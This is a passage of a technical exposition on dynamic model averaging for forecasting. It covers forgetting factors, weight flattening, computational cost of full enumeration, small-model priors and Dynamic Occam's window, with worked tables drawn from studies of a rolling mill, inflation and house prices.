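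If all subsets have equal weight, each predictor's inclusion probability is 0.5, so a value near 0.5 can reflect a lack of evidence. Two similar predictors can also divide the weight between them. In the example, neither inclusion probability exceeds 0.6, but the regressions with at least one predictor have a combined weight of 0.80.

### How old forecasts lose influence

Comparing two regressions, k and l, shows exactly how α treats past forecasts. The totals in the denominators cancel when one weight is divided by the other, which leaves

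$$\log\frac{\pi_{t|t,k}}{\pi_{t|t,l}}=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{t-1|t-1,k}}{\pi_{t-1|t-1,l}}+\log\frac{p_k(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}{p_l(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}$$

Each quarter, the old log odds shrink by the factor α, and the newest log ratio of predictive likelihoods enters in full. With equal starting weights, repeated substitution gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t|t,k}}{\pi_{t|t,l}}=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\alpha^{i}\log\frac{p_k(y_{t-i}\mid y_{1:t-i-1})}{p_l(y_{t-i}\mid y_{1:t-i-1})}$$

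A forecast made $i$ quarters ago therefore counts $\alpha^i$ times as much as the latest one, just as λ discounts old observations in the coefficient estimates. If α = 1, all forecasts count equally and the weights are the same as in BMA. If λ = 1 as well, the coefficients are constant and DMA becomes standard BMA for ordinary regressions, computed one observation at a time.

Forgetting reduces the influence of old evidence on the weights, but it also limits how much weight the better regression can receive. Suppose regression A's log predictive likelihood is 0.05 higher than B's in each of 100 quarters, and B's is then 0.05 higher than A's in each quarter that follows.

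| α | Odds in favor of A after 100 quarters | Further quarters until B catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (BMA) | 148 to 1 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 24 to 1 | 49 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 to 1 | 14 |

At α = 0.95, the log odds cannot exceed 0.05/(1−0.95) = 1, however long A stays ahead. Weights that respond within a few years will therefore barely reflect small but lasting differences between regressions.

Flattening also has a much larger effect when there are many models. If one of four regressions has a weight of 0.50 and the others share the rest equally, flattening at α = 0.95 reduces the largest weight to 0.49. If 16,383 other regressions share the rest instead of three, the largest weight falls to 0.38 in a single quarter, because the tiny weights grow by a large proportion. An α that works well for a handful of models may therefore be too low for a full enumeration.

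### Why K filters are enough

The weight recursion replaces the transition matrix, but the coefficients still depend on which of the K^T possible histories of models occurred. To avoid tracking these histories, Raftery and colleagues give each regression its own coefficients and update them every quarter as if that regression had always applied. They argue that the forecast requires regression k's coefficients only when regression k currently applies. This approximation reduces the computation to K runs of the Kalman filter.

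They also considered a single coefficient vector shared by all the models, with zeros for excluded predictors. But predictors are often correlated, and when one of two correlated predictors leaves the regression, the other's coefficient is likely to jump because it picks up some of the missing predictor's effect. A random walk with small shocks describes such a jump poorly.

With separate updating, a regression's coefficients keep adjusting to new data even when it forecasts badly. For instance, a regression with only the Treasury bill rate would keep updating after 1980, when the bill rate stopped being useful for predicting inflation. If the bill rate became useful again, its coefficient would start from the recent estimate, which would reflect little of the 1970s relationship.

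### The rolling-mill test

The original application was a mill that reduces metal strip from a nominal thickness of 1,398 microns to 1,180, usually to within 10 microns. Sensors recorded four possible predictors: the thickness of the incoming strip, the position of the rolls, the rolling force and the ratio of the strip's exit speed to its entry speed. The gauge that measured the output thickness sat some distance beyond the rolls, so each of its measurements arrived 24 samples late. The data contain 19,058 samples from one strip.

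Raftery and colleagues began with three models from earlier work. Two came from the physics of the mill. The third came from exploring data and used incoming thickness, roll position and speed ratio. They then enlarged the set to 17 models, made up of all 16 subsets of the four predictors and one physical model that also contains a product of two of them. They set α and λ to 0.99.

| Method | MSFE, samples 26–200 | Errors above 10 microns, samples 26–200 | MSFE, samples 201–19,058 |
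|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three earlier models | 77.5 | 46 | 20.7 |
| DMA with 3 models | 76.1 | 45 | 20.7 |
| DMA with 17 models | 68.9 | 42 | 20.6 |

In the unstable early period, DMA with 17 models had an MSFE 11% below that of the best earlier model. A small regression with only incoming thickness and roll position had a high weight at first, but weight shifted to larger regressions as data accumulated. Raftery and colleagues suggest that simple models helped early on because there was too little data to estimate complex ones reliably. After sample 200, the methods performed almost equally well.

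These results are good evidence that averaging over more models did no harm, but weaker evidence that it helped, because the early gain comes from 175 consecutive samples of one strip. The comparison also omits the individual forecasts of the added regressions, so the small regression favored early on might have done as well alone. The prior variances came from the whole strip's data, which an operator would not have had at the start, although reasonable changes to these variances had little effect.

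To test whether the weights could follow a change of model, a simulation kept the mill's predictors but generated new outputs. For the first 12,000 samples the output depended on incoming thickness and roll position, and after that it also depended on the speed ratio. The correct model had the highest weight for 69% of the samples before the change and 65% after. In a direct comparison of the two models, the odds favored the correct one about 80% of the time in both periods, and less than 1% of the time they favored the wrong one by more than 3 to 1.

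The weights thus responded to the change but never settled completely. In another simulation, where nothing changed, the correct model had the highest weight only 73% of the time. At α = 0.99 the weights depend mostly on the last few hundred samples, so they keep fluctuating no matter how long the series is.

### When a weight reaches zero

One very poor forecast can make a model's weight so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The weight then stays at zero, because DMA only raises it to a power and multiplies it. Raftery and colleagues therefore add a small constant, c = 0.001/K, to each $\pi^{\alpha}$ before dividing by the new total.

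This constant strongly affects how the weights respond to change. Yusupova and colleagues simulated 300 observations, the first 100 from one known normal distribution, the next 100 from a second and the last 100 from a third. The means were 1, 0 and −2.5, and the standard deviations were 2, 0.8 and 0.3. Without the constant, α = 0.99 left almost all the weight on the first distribution throughout, and even with α = 0.90 the weights did not follow the second change. With c = 0.001/3, the weights followed both changes. After the first change, they moved faster with this constant and α = 0.99 than with c = $10^{-20}$ and α = 0.90. A larger constant also made the weights more variable between changes.

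The example is extreme, since the means of the first and third distributions are almost 12 standard deviations apart. Rounding also causes part of the failure. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022) point out in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series* that working with logarithms of the weights would at least reduce the need for the constant.

However, c also affects the weights when rounding is no problem. At α = 1, adding it gives

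$$\pi_{t|t-1,k}=\frac{\pi_{t-1|t-1,k}+c}{1+Kc}$$

A simple Markov-switching model would produce the same result if, each period, there were a probability of about 0.1% that the model was replaced by one drawn at random from all K. The constant is therefore an assumption about model change. The code of Koop and Korobilis (2009) uses $10^{-20}$, whereas the eDMA package has no constant, so two DMA programs can give different weights even with the same data, α and λ.

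### Fixed values and grids

The simplest choice is to fix both forgetting factors in advance. Raftery and colleagues found no gain from setting α and λ separately, and values between 0.97 and 0.995 gave similar results in their rolling mill application. Koop and Korobilis (2009) used the values 0.99 and 0.95 for both factors. Catania and Nonejad report that results in economic applications usually change little for α between 0.98 and 1 but are more sensitive to λ. They recommend an α close to 0.99 for monthly and quarterly data.

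A forecaster can instead let the data choose λ from a grid of values. Raftery and colleagues suggested treating each combination of a predictor set and a λ as a separate model. Dangl and Halling developed the idea in a 2012 study of stock returns, and Catania and Nonejad's eDMA package implements a version of it. For each value $\lambda_j$, the package calculates a full set of model weights. It then weights the values of λ by the predictive likelihoods of the resulting averages, so that the overall weight of predictor set i is

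$$\Pr(M_i\mid y_{1:t})=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Pr(M_i\mid\lambda_j,y_{1:t})\,\Pr(\lambda_j\mid y_{1:t})$$

With d values in the grid, this takes dK filters. The default grid of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 therefore triples the computation.

Dangl and Halling set α = 1. Yusupova and colleagues object that this assumes the best λ stays the same over time. The eDMA package relaxes the assumption by applying α to the weights of the λ values as well. Another R package, described in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Economics and Finance with fDMA*, puts all dK combinations into one pool and flattens them together. The two approaches give the same weights only when α = 1. Flattening one large pool shifts weight toward values of λ for which many regressions perform about equally well.

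The grid also lets a forecaster split the forecast variance into four parts: the average error variance, the average uncertainty about the coefficients, the variation in forecasts between predictor sets, and the variation between values of λ. The forecaster can then see whether uncertainty about which predictors to use makes much difference to the forecast at a given date.

In *Forecasting Equity Premia using Bayesian Dynamic Model Averaging*, Beckmann and Schüssler (2014) also put α on a grid. They flatten the weights with each value of α and average the results, giving more weight to the values that have produced better forecasts. The grid can run from α = 0, where all models count equally, to α = 1, which gives BMA. It takes much less computation than a grid for λ because α affects only how the forecasts are combined, so the Kalman filters need to run only once. In their monthly data on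 US stock returns from 1927 to 2012, more flexible versions generally gave investors larger gains, but these gains came mostly from short periods around 1973–75 and 2008–09.

DMA also works outside regression. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* uses it to combine five filters that correct forecast densities at different speeds, including one that never changes. The weights can then move toward a faster filter when the forecasts start to go wrong in a new way.

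### Tuning λ continuously

Yusupova and colleagues replace the grid with a separate λ for each regression and update each λ every quarter. After each outcome, their algorithm calculates how a slightly different λ would have changed the squared forecast error, then moves λ in the direction that would have reduced it. ADAM, a gradient method widely used to train neural networks, sets the size of the step.

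In simulations with 1,000 observations, λ fell below 0.90 after all the coefficients were halved, then rose toward one as the estimates caught up. It also stayed close to the true value when the data came from a model with a constant λ. The speed of adjustment is a concern for economic data because, after the largest change, λ took up to 100 observations to reach its lowest values, which is 25 years of quarterly data.

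The second part of their method replaces the DMA weights with an algorithm called ConfHedge. It comes from research on prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning that studies how to combine forecasts without assuming a model for the data. For regression k, let $\ell_{t,k}$ be half the squared forecast error. The algorithm first reduces the weights of regressions with large errors:

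$$\tilde w_{t,k}=\frac{w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta_t\ell_{t,k}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}w_{t,l}\,e^{-\eta_t\ell_{t,l}}}$$

It then spreads a small share of the total weight equally over all the regressions:

$$w_{t+1,k}=\frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}+\frac{t}{t+1}\,\tilde w_{t,k}$$

The equal share serves a similar purpose to the constant c, but its size is explicit. After 100 quarters, it is about 1% of the total. The algorithm calculates the learning rate $\eta_t$ from past losses, so the user has nothing to set.

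V'yugin and Trunov proved a bound on how much worse ConfHedge can perform than the best sequence of regressions, or of fixed mixtures of them, chosen in hindsight with at most L changes. ConfHedge's total loss exceeds that sequence's by no more than a known amount, which depends on L and on the range of the losses. The bound holds for any data, including data that none of the regressions describes correctly. But if all the regressions forecast badly, ConfHedge may too. The permitted excess could also be large compared with the total loss over a short economic sample.

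Yusupova and colleagues tested the complete method on quarterly growth in real house prices in 13 UK regions. The candidate predictors were eleven economic variables, such as unemployment and mortgage rates, plus past price growth in one to five neighboring regions. The table compares forecasts for 1995 to 2017 with those of an AR(1), a regression on the previous quarter's growth alone.

| Method | Average MSFE relative to AR(1) | Regions with a higher MSFE than AR(1) |
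|---|---|---|
| Adaptive DMA | 15% lower | 0 |
| DMA with a grid for λ and α = 1 | 10% lower | 3 |
| BMA | 7% lower | 4 |
| DMA, λ = α = 0.99 | 6% lower | 4 |
| DMA, λ = α = 0.95 | 6% lower | 4 |
| One TVP regression with all predictors | 12% higher | 7 |

Adaptive DMA did best overall, although the grid version had significantly lower errors in three regions. Surprisingly, DMA with fixed forgetting factors did no better on average than BMA, which has no forgetting. Each fixed value worked well in some regions and badly in others. In East Anglia, for example, the MSFE was 3% above the AR(1)'s with factors of 0.99 and 24% above it with factors of 0.95.

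These results support choosing the forgetting rate from the data. They don't show whether the improvement came from the adaptive λ or the ConfHedge weights, since the method changes both at once.

### Weights based on other measures of success

DMA judges models by their predictive likelihoods, but a forecaster may care about something else. Bernaciak and Griffin generalize the recursion by letting the user choose a score $S_{t,k}$, with higher values for better forecasts:

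$$\pi_{t|t-1,k}\propto\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\alpha^{i-1}S_{t-i,k}\right)$$

If the score is the log predictive likelihood, this is DMA except that the latest score has a weight of 1 instead of α. For an investor, the score could instead measure the performance of a portfolio based on the forecasts.

A log predictive likelihood has a natural scale, whereas squared errors depend on the units of the data. Measuring inflation in basis points instead of percentage points would multiply the squared errors by 10,000 and put almost all the weight on one model. ConfHedge handles this problem by adjusting its learning rate to the size of past losses.

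Bernaciak and Griffin also apply the discounting in layers. The first layer combines the models separately for each α in a grid. The second layer scores these combinations and weights them with another discount factor, so the effective α can change over time. Their method beat competing methods at forecasting exchange rates with 32 to 2,048 forecasts per period. They use a second application, to US inflation with only four models, to illustrate the method's limits.

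DMA and BMA score each model by itself, although the forecaster wants a good mixture. Suppose inflation follows one model in a random 60% of quarters and a mirror-image model in the other 40%. BMA will eventually put all its weight on the more common model, even though a 60–40 mixture would have a better average log score. If α is below one, DMA avoids permanently putting all its weight on one model, but its weights then follow chance runs in recent quarters instead of settling near 60–40.

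Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, choose weights that improve the log score of the mixture itself, a method they call online Bayesian stacking. It beat both DMA and BMA in all their tests, which used Gaussian processes, neural networks and volatility models. These results seriously challenge DMA's weighting rule, but the tests did not include thousands of overlapping regressions, where good mixture weights may be harder to learn from a short sample.

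### Does α describe how models change?

An explicit switching model has transition probabilities that a researcher can interpret and estimate, whereas DMA has only α. Belmonte and Koop (2013), in *Model Switching and Model Averaging in Time-Varying Parameter Regression Models*, note that using α this way does not come from any particular statistical model of switching. No fixed transition matrix could produce the flattening step for all possible weights, because a transition matrix transforms the weights linearly and raising them to a power is nonlinear.

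Raftery and colleagues answer with Smith and Miller's 1986 argument that the data are informative about the weights before and after each transition but contain no additional information about the matrix between them. Many matrices lead to the same flattened weights at a given date. Under one, a new model is drawn every quarter with probabilities equal to those weights, and under another, the current model nearly always continues. Both give the same forecast for that quarter, so a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them.

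This answer is convincing for forecasts one quarter ahead but less satisfactory for other questions. For instance, DMA cannot estimate how long the current model is likely to last. It also does not use later data to revise its past weights, which a switching model can do. This is a drawback for a historian who wants to know which variables mattered in 1980.

Belmonte and Koop tested how much the missing process matters. They forecast US consumer price inflation a year ahead with four regressions, each based on a different existing forecast: a survey of professionals, a survey of consumers, an AR(1) and the latest inflation rate. The sample ran from 1981 to 2011, and they evaluated the forecasts from 1996 onward. They compared DMA with a Markov-switching model estimated by MCMC, then repeated the exercise with all 15 combinations of the four forecasts.

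| Method | Models | MSFE relative to a no-change forecast | Sum of log predictive likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov switching | 4 | 0.401 | −91.5 |
| DMA, λ = α = 0.99 | 4 | 0.598 | −90.8 |
| Markov switching | 15 | 0.614 | −113.5 |
| DMA, λ = α = 0.99 | 15 | 0.598 | −90.8 |

With four models, the switching model's MSFE was a third lower than DMA's, but their predictive likelihoods were nearly equal. Both methods favored the consumer survey most of the time, but the switching model moved between forecasts more abruptly. The gap in MSFE may not be due to α alone, because the two methods also estimated coefficient drift and error variances differently.

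With 15 models, the switching model lost its advantage in MSFE, and its predictive likelihoods became much worse. Belmonte and Koop blame the 15 × 15 transition matrix, which has too many entries to estimate from so few quarters. The prior may also have contributed. If they kept the values listed in their appendix, the prior probability that a model continues into the next quarter fell from 80% with four models to 46% with 15. The larger switching model took several hours to run, compared with several seconds for DMA.

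## What it costs to average over every subset

With forgetting, DMA doesn't need a transition matrix or have to track an exponentially growing number of model histories. It still needs one Kalman filter update per subset per quarter, so fourteen predictors and 196 quarters require 16,384 × 196, or about 3.2 million, updates.

Forgetting does not reduce the number of subsets, however. Adding one predictor doubles the work, as does doubling the length of the sample. Some versions of DMA, including that of Yusupova and colleagues, leave out the empty subset, but this saves only one of the 2^p regressions.

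### Time and memory

Raftery and colleagues needed a fast method because the rolling mill produced a new sample every 40 milliseconds when the strip moved at one meter per second. Their R code took about 2 milliseconds per model per sample on a 2005 laptop. They projected that newer hardware would make it at least four times faster and a compiled language at least ten times faster, which together would cut the time to about 0.05 milliseconds on good 2008 equipment. With 20 milliseconds available per sample, that would allow about 400 models, enough for every subset of eight predictors but not of nine.

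Economic data arrive much more slowly, but there are often more candidate predictors. The table applies the projected speed to four values of p. The largest is similar to the number of predictors in Koop and Korobilis (2018), who did not enumerate every subset.

| Candidates (p) | Regressions (2^p) | Time for one date | Time for 196 quarters | Memory for covariance matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
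| 14 | 16,384 | 0.8 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 7 MB |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 28 minutes | 3.8 days | 44 GB |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.7 years | 341 years | 3.6 million GB |
| 443 | 2 × 10^133 | 4 × 10^121 years | 7 × 10^123 years | 9 × 10^129 GB |

These figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements. They assume every regression takes equally long to update, but the work grows roughly with the square of the number of coefficients, so the times for large p are too low.

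The memory column covers only the current covariance matrices, at eight bytes (double precision) per entry. A regression with j predictors has a matrix with j² entries, which averages p(p+1)/4 over all subsets. At p = 25 this gives 162.5 entries per regression, or 44 GB for all of them. Adding an intercept and two lags of inflation to every regression raises the total to 66 GB. Since the matrices are symmetric, a program can save almost half of this memory by storing each pair of equal entries once. But at p = 40 even the model weights, at one number per regression, take 8,800 GB.

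A forecaster who wants only next quarter's forecast has three months to compute it, so 28 minutes is no obstacle. The time for the whole sample matters more for research, because testing DMA on past data requires an update at every date. One pass produces forecasts for all dates, but each additional forecast horizon or measure of inflation requires another pass.

Using a grid of forgetting factors adds to the computation. With g values each for λ and α, running DMA separately for every pair multiplies the work by g², so five values of each would mean 25 runs. A more efficient program runs the Kalman filters only once for each λ, but it still has to update g² sets of weights.

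### What faster software achieved

According to Catania and Nonejad, standard software can usually handle 1,000 to 3,000 combinations of predictors, the number produced by ten or eleven candidates. They say this limit is why Koop and Korobilis (2009) kept the lags of inflation in every regression, which held the number of combinations at 2^14, or 16,384. Making three lags optional would have raised it to 2^17, or 131,072.

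Catania and Nonejad's eDMA package is written mainly in C++, a compiled language, and divides the work among processor cores. They compared it with dma, an older package that is written entirely in R and uses one core. With 16 predictors, 500 simulated observations and a single value of λ, eDMA took 1.48 minutes and dma took 37.57, about 25 times as long.

The largest reported speedup of eDMA over dma, 133-fold, came from a much smaller problem with eight predictors and 100 observations. With 1,000 observations, eDMA was 13 to 15 times faster for every number of predictors tested. These comparisons somewhat understate eDMA's advantage, because it also computed DMS forecasts and a variance decomposition, and the times for dma excluded building the list of subsets.

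Even so, a 25-fold speedup allows fewer than five extra predictors in the same time, since five would multiply the work by 32. Likewise, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle about ten more.

Catania and Nonejad also ran eDMA on US inflation with 15 economic predictors and four optional lags. The 19 candidates and 11 values for λ gave 5,767,168 combinations, and the program processed 202 quarters in 23.8 minutes on a laptop processor. That is about 1.2 microseconds per update, 40 times faster than Raftery and colleagues had projected. At this speed, processing one date would take 0.02 seconds for p = 14, 41 seconds for p = 25 and 16 days for p = 40. In one day, the laptop could process 196 quarters with about 28 predictors, and 1,000 laptops could process them with about 38.

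Memory use improved less. A simple program might save each model's weight and predictive likelihood for every quarter, which would take about 19 GB in the inflation example. The eDMA package keeps these numbers for only two consecutive quarters. With 300 observations on a computer with 16 GB of memory, it could handle 4.2 million combinations, compared with 2.1 million for dma, which is enough for one more predictor. Catania (2025), in *eDMA*, describes a newer release that still uses parallel computing but runs sequentially if the necessary library is missing.

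Some methods for ordinary regression avoid examining every subset. Steel describes work by Hanck, who used a leaps-and-bounds algorithm to find the best regression for a dataset with 41 possible determinants of economic growth. The algorithm can rule out whole groups of regressions without fitting each one because the goal is to find only the best. An exact DMA forecast, however, requires the weight of every regression, including those that contribute almost nothing.

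Much of the computation may therefore be wasted. In the rolling-mill test, only four of the 17 models had more than negligible weight after roughly the first 25 samples. Raftery and colleagues acknowledged that running every model may be infeasible in much larger problems. They suggested updating only the more promising models, and *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) develops this idea.

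### Equal weights favor large regressions

Full enumeration would have statistical problems even with unlimited computing power. Equal starting weights give each predictor an inclusion probability of 0.5, so the expected number of predictors is p/2, even though the weights seem neutral.

With 14 candidates, the expected number of predictors is seven, and the chance of three or fewer is 2.9%. With 40 candidates, the expected number is 20, and the chance of three or fewer is about one in 100 million. With 443, the expected number is about 222, more than the 196 quarters in the inflation sample.

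This happens because there are far more medium-sized subsets than small ones. Steel gives the example of 67 candidate predictors, for which there are about 870 million regressions with seven predictors and 1.4 × 10^19 with 33. If every regression has the same weight, those with 33 predictors together have 16 billion times as much weight as those with seven.

### Near-duplicate predictors

Economic datasets often contain several measures of nearly the same thing. Suppose real activity and money growth are equally useful for forecasting inflation, and the forecaster has five almost identical measures of activity but only one of money. The six regressions with a single predictor have about the same predictive likelihoods, so each receives about one-sixth of the weight among them. Activity then has about five times as much total weight as money because the forecaster collected more measures of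 it.

Statisticians call this spreading of weight over similar models "dilution," and Steel reviews priors that try to correct it. One type reduces the prior weight of regressions whose predictors are highly correlated, commonly by multiplying the weight by the determinant of their correlation matrix. For two predictors with a correlation of 0.95, the determinant is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the regression containing both loses about 90% of its prior weight. However, this does not correct the example above, because the determinant is 1 for a regression with one predictor.

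Grouping similar regressions addresses that problem more directly. If activity and money each receive half the prior weight, adding another activity measure only divides activity's half into smaller parts. Durlauf and coauthors used such a prior to give equal weight to theories of economic growth instead of individual regressions.

The correction may matter more for interpreting a model than for forecasting with it. Steel cites a study by Moser and Hofmarcher of economic growth in Africa, which compared a uniform prior with a dilution prior. The two priors had similar predictive performance but gave very different inclusion probabilities. That is plausible because regressions with near-duplicate predictors make similar forecasts, so how the weight is divided among them has little effect. A forecast could still suffer if a large group of duplicates drew weight away from a different kind of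 predictor.

### How flattening spreads the weight

Forgetting keeps pulling the weights back toward equality, and the pull becomes stronger as the number of regressions grows.

If one regression has half of the weight and all the others share the other half equally, the leader's weight after one flattening step is

$$\frac{(1/2)^\alpha}{(1/2)^\alpha+(2^p-1)\left[\dfrac{1}{2(2^p-1)}\right]^\alpha}=\frac{1}{1+(2^p-1)^{1-\alpha}}$$

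At α = 0.95, the leading model's weight falls from one-half to about one-third when p = 20 and one-fifth when p = 40. It returns to one-half after the next outcome only if the model's predictive likelihood is $(2^p-1)^{1-\alpha}$ times that of the other models.

This requirement is easier to judge in terms of forecast errors. If all forecasts are normal with the correct variance, the average log ratio of two models' predictive likelihoods is half the log ratio of their error variances. For the leader to keep half of the weight over time, each rival's error variance must therefore be roughly $(2^p-1)^{2(1-\alpha)}$ times the leader's.

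| Candidates (p) | Leader's weight after flattening, α = 0.99 | Leader's weight after flattening, α = 0.95 | Required variance ratio, α = 0.99 | Required variance ratio, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 16 |
| 443 | 0.04 | 0.0000002 | 465 | 2 × 10^13 |

With 14 candidate predictors and α = 0.99, the leading regression needs only a modest advantage. With 40 candidates and α = 0.95, the error variance of every other regression would have to be 16 times that of the leading one, which is unrealistic when many of them contain the same useful predictors.

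This hypothetical example is the worst case for a leading regression with half of the weight, because flattening reduces its weight most when the other regressions have equal weights. In practice, their weights are unequal, since some regressions forecast much worse than others. Large regressions in particular often have wide forecast densities, which reduce their weights quarter after quarter.

DMA can favor small models despite flattening, as the inflation results show. With 14 candidates, Koop and Korobilis (2009) found an expected model size of at most about three for one-quarter forecasts, compared with seven under equal weights. In Catania and Nonejad's inflation example, with 19 candidates and α = 0.99, the average inclusion probabilities added up to 4.8, compared with 9.5 under equal weights. Only import prices and the first lag of inflation had average probabilities above one-half.

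The same example suggests that a much longer list of predictors could lead to large models even if each predictor had a small inclusion probability. Fifteen of the 19 candidates had average inclusion probabilities of 0.25 or less, but together they accounted for about half of the expected model size. If a forecaster added 400 weak predictors, each with an inclusion probability of 0.15, the expected size would rise by 60. The actual increase could be smaller, because the probabilities might fall as the list grew.

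### Priors that favor small regressions

A forecaster who expects only a few predictors to be useful can say so in the prior. The simplest way is to give each predictor the same prior inclusion probability w, independently of the others. A regression with j predictors then has prior probability

$$\Pr(M_k)=w^j(1-w)^{p-j}$$

If each of p candidate predictors is included independently with prior probability w, the expected number of predictors in the model is wp. Setting w = 0.5 gives every subset equal prior weight. With 40 candidates, setting w = 3/40 gives an expected model size of three.

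This prior can put too much probability on a narrow range of predictor counts. Ley and Steel therefore recommend treating w as unknown and giving it a Beta distribution over values between zero and one. They suggest parameters 1 and (p−m)/m, where m is the expected number of predictors. The table compares the resulting priors for 40 candidate predictors.

| Prior | Expected size | Three or fewer predictors | Seven or more predictors |
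|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every subset | 20 | 0.000001% | nearly 100% |
| Fixed w = 3/40 | 3 | 65% | 3% |
| Unknown w, m = 3 | 3 | 67% | 13% |

The last two priors have the same expected model size, but the one with unknown w assigns much more probability to larger regressions. Steel explains that this makes the results less sensitive to the choice of m. Treating w as unknown also adjusts for the number of candidate predictors. In work by Scott and Berger, adding useless candidates lowered the inclusion probabilities when w was unknown but not when it was fixed.

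Treating w as unknown also has theoretical support when there are many candidates. Steel reports a result by Moreno and coauthors that, in regressions with constant coefficients, BMA with equal weight on every subset eventually identifies the correct model if the number of candidates grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size. If w instead has a uniform distribution, the number of candidates can grow as fast as the sample. These results concern very large samples, so they do not give a safe number of predictors for 196 quarters.

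In DMA, a preference for small models fades if it enters only through the starting weights, because the prior log odds are multiplied by α each quarter, just as the evidence from old forecasts is. With w = 3/40, the prior odds against including one more predictor are 37 to 3, or about 12 to 1. After 100 quarters, this prior contributes odds of only 2.5 to 1 at α = 0.99 and 1.01 to 1 at α = 0.95.

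One way to preserve the preference is to flatten the weights toward the prior instead of toward equality:

$$\pi_{t|t-1,k}\propto \pi_{t-1|t-1,k}^{\alpha}\,\Pr(M_k)^{1-\alpha}$$

Without new evidence, weights that start at the prior now stay there. Old forecasts still lose influence at the same rate, but the prior odds of 12 to 1 against an extra predictor do not weaken over time. With equal prior probabilities, the formula reduces to ordinary DMA.

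A prior that favors small models too strongly can also make predictions worse. Steel cites a study by Giannone and coauthors of prediction problems in macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance, in which priors tightly focused on small models produced sparse regressions that fit and predicted less well. The study's prior was extreme, since it expected fewer than one predictor. Steel recommends checking how much the results change under different priors, and is skeptical of conventional values of m. A popular choice in economics is seven, which Steel suspects may go back to the limited computing power available for early studies of economic growth.

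## Averaging over part of the model space

Priors that favor small regressions change the weights in DMA but not the number of Kalman filters it runs. Forecasters can avoid running most of these filters by searching only near the regressions that currently forecast well, or by combining the predictors into a few summary variables before running DMA.

### Dynamic Occam's window

Onorante and Raftery's search method in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* extends Occam's window, a rule that Madigan and Raftery proposed in 1994 for static model averaging. The rule drops any model whose probability is less than a fraction C of the best model's. Madigan and Raftery used C = 1/20, and later users chose lower values, which keep more models.

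The dynamic version holds a current set of regressions and revises it every quarter in four steps:

1. Forecast: average the forecasts of the current regressions, using their flattened weights.
2. Expand: add every regression that differs from a current one by a single predictor.
3. Assess: when the outcome arrives, update the weights of all the regressions in the expanded set.
4. Reduce: keep regression k only if $\pi_{t|t,k}\ge C\max_l\pi_{t|t,l}$, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one.

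A forecaster can also expand the set before forecasting and average over the larger set.

A newly added regression has no coefficients or weight, so the algorithm estimates it from the start of the sample, which also gives its predictive likelihoods for earlier quarters. In DMA, the odds between two regressions do not depend on any other regression, so one added late can have the same odds against those already included as it would under full enumeration.

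The method assumes that the forecaster starts with a usable set of regressions and that the relevant regressions change gradually, so that next quarter's are close to this quarter's. Onorante and Raftery consider both assumptions reasonable for macroeconomic data.

### One pass with four predictors

Suppose the candidate predictors are the unemployment rate (U), the Treasury bill rate (R), survey expectations (E) and money growth (M), which have 16 subsets. The current set of models contains only the regression on E and the regression on both U and E (UE), so the forecast averages these two.

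The neighbors of E are UE, RE, EM and the regression with no predictors. The neighbors of UE are U, E, URE and UEM. Without duplicates, the expanded set has eight regressions. The table shows hypothetical weights after the outcome arrives.

| Regression | New weight | Fraction of the best weight | Kept at C = 1/20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE | 0.40 | 1.00 | yes |
| E | 0.22 | 0.55 | yes |
| URE | 0.14 | 0.35 | yes |
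| UE | 0.12 | 0.30 | yes |
| EM | 0.07 | 0.18 | yes |
| UEM | 0.03 | 0.08 | yes |
| no predictors | 0.01 | 0.03 | no |
| U | 0.01 | 0.03 | no |

The next forecast averages over six regressions, and the next expansion reaches every subset except RM and URM. The search soon covers almost every subset when there are four candidates, so it saves little computation. With 30 candidates, each regression has only 30 neighbors among the 1.07 billion subsets.

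### What the search costs

Let N be the average number of regressions that the algorithm evaluates each quarter. Onorante and Raftery count one filter update, or one ordinary regression, as one operation. The approximate costs are then

$$\text{full enumeration: } 2^pT,\qquad \text{window: } N\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The second formula assumes that the algorithm re-estimates each regression from the start of the sample every quarter. A regression evaluated in quarter t needs t updates, so one evaluated every quarter needs 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T+1)/2 updates in total. The window requires fewer updates than full enumeration if N is below $2^{p+1}/(T+1)$. The table uses N = 10,000.

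| Candidates (p) | Quarters (T) | Full enumeration, millions of operations | Window, millions of operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 1.5 | 10.35 | window 7 times slower |
| 20 | 45 | 47 | 10.35 | window 5 times faster |
| 25 | 45 | 1,510 | 10.35 | window 146 times faster |
| 30 | 45 | 48,318 | 10.35 | window 4,668 times faster |
| 20 | 196 | 206 | 193 | about equal |
| 30 | 196 | 210,453 | 193 | window 1,090 times faster |

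The worked example in the 2014 preprint contains an error. For T = 45, p = 25 and N = 1,000, it gives 10.35 million operations and a speedup of about 150, but the formula gives 1.035 million operations and a speedup of about 1,460. The printed figures fit N = 10,000. The 2016 journal version uses N = 10,000 and p = 30, and its numbers are consistent.

Even the corrected example may overstate the speedup, because N should include the regressions added in the second step. In the euro-area test described below, the expanded set was up to about ten times as large as the retained one. If the algorithm retains 10,000 regressions but evaluates 100,000, the speedup for p = 30 falls to about 470. However, a program that saved the filters of retained regressions would need less computation, because it would have to start only the new ones from the beginning.

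### Nowcasting euro-area GDP

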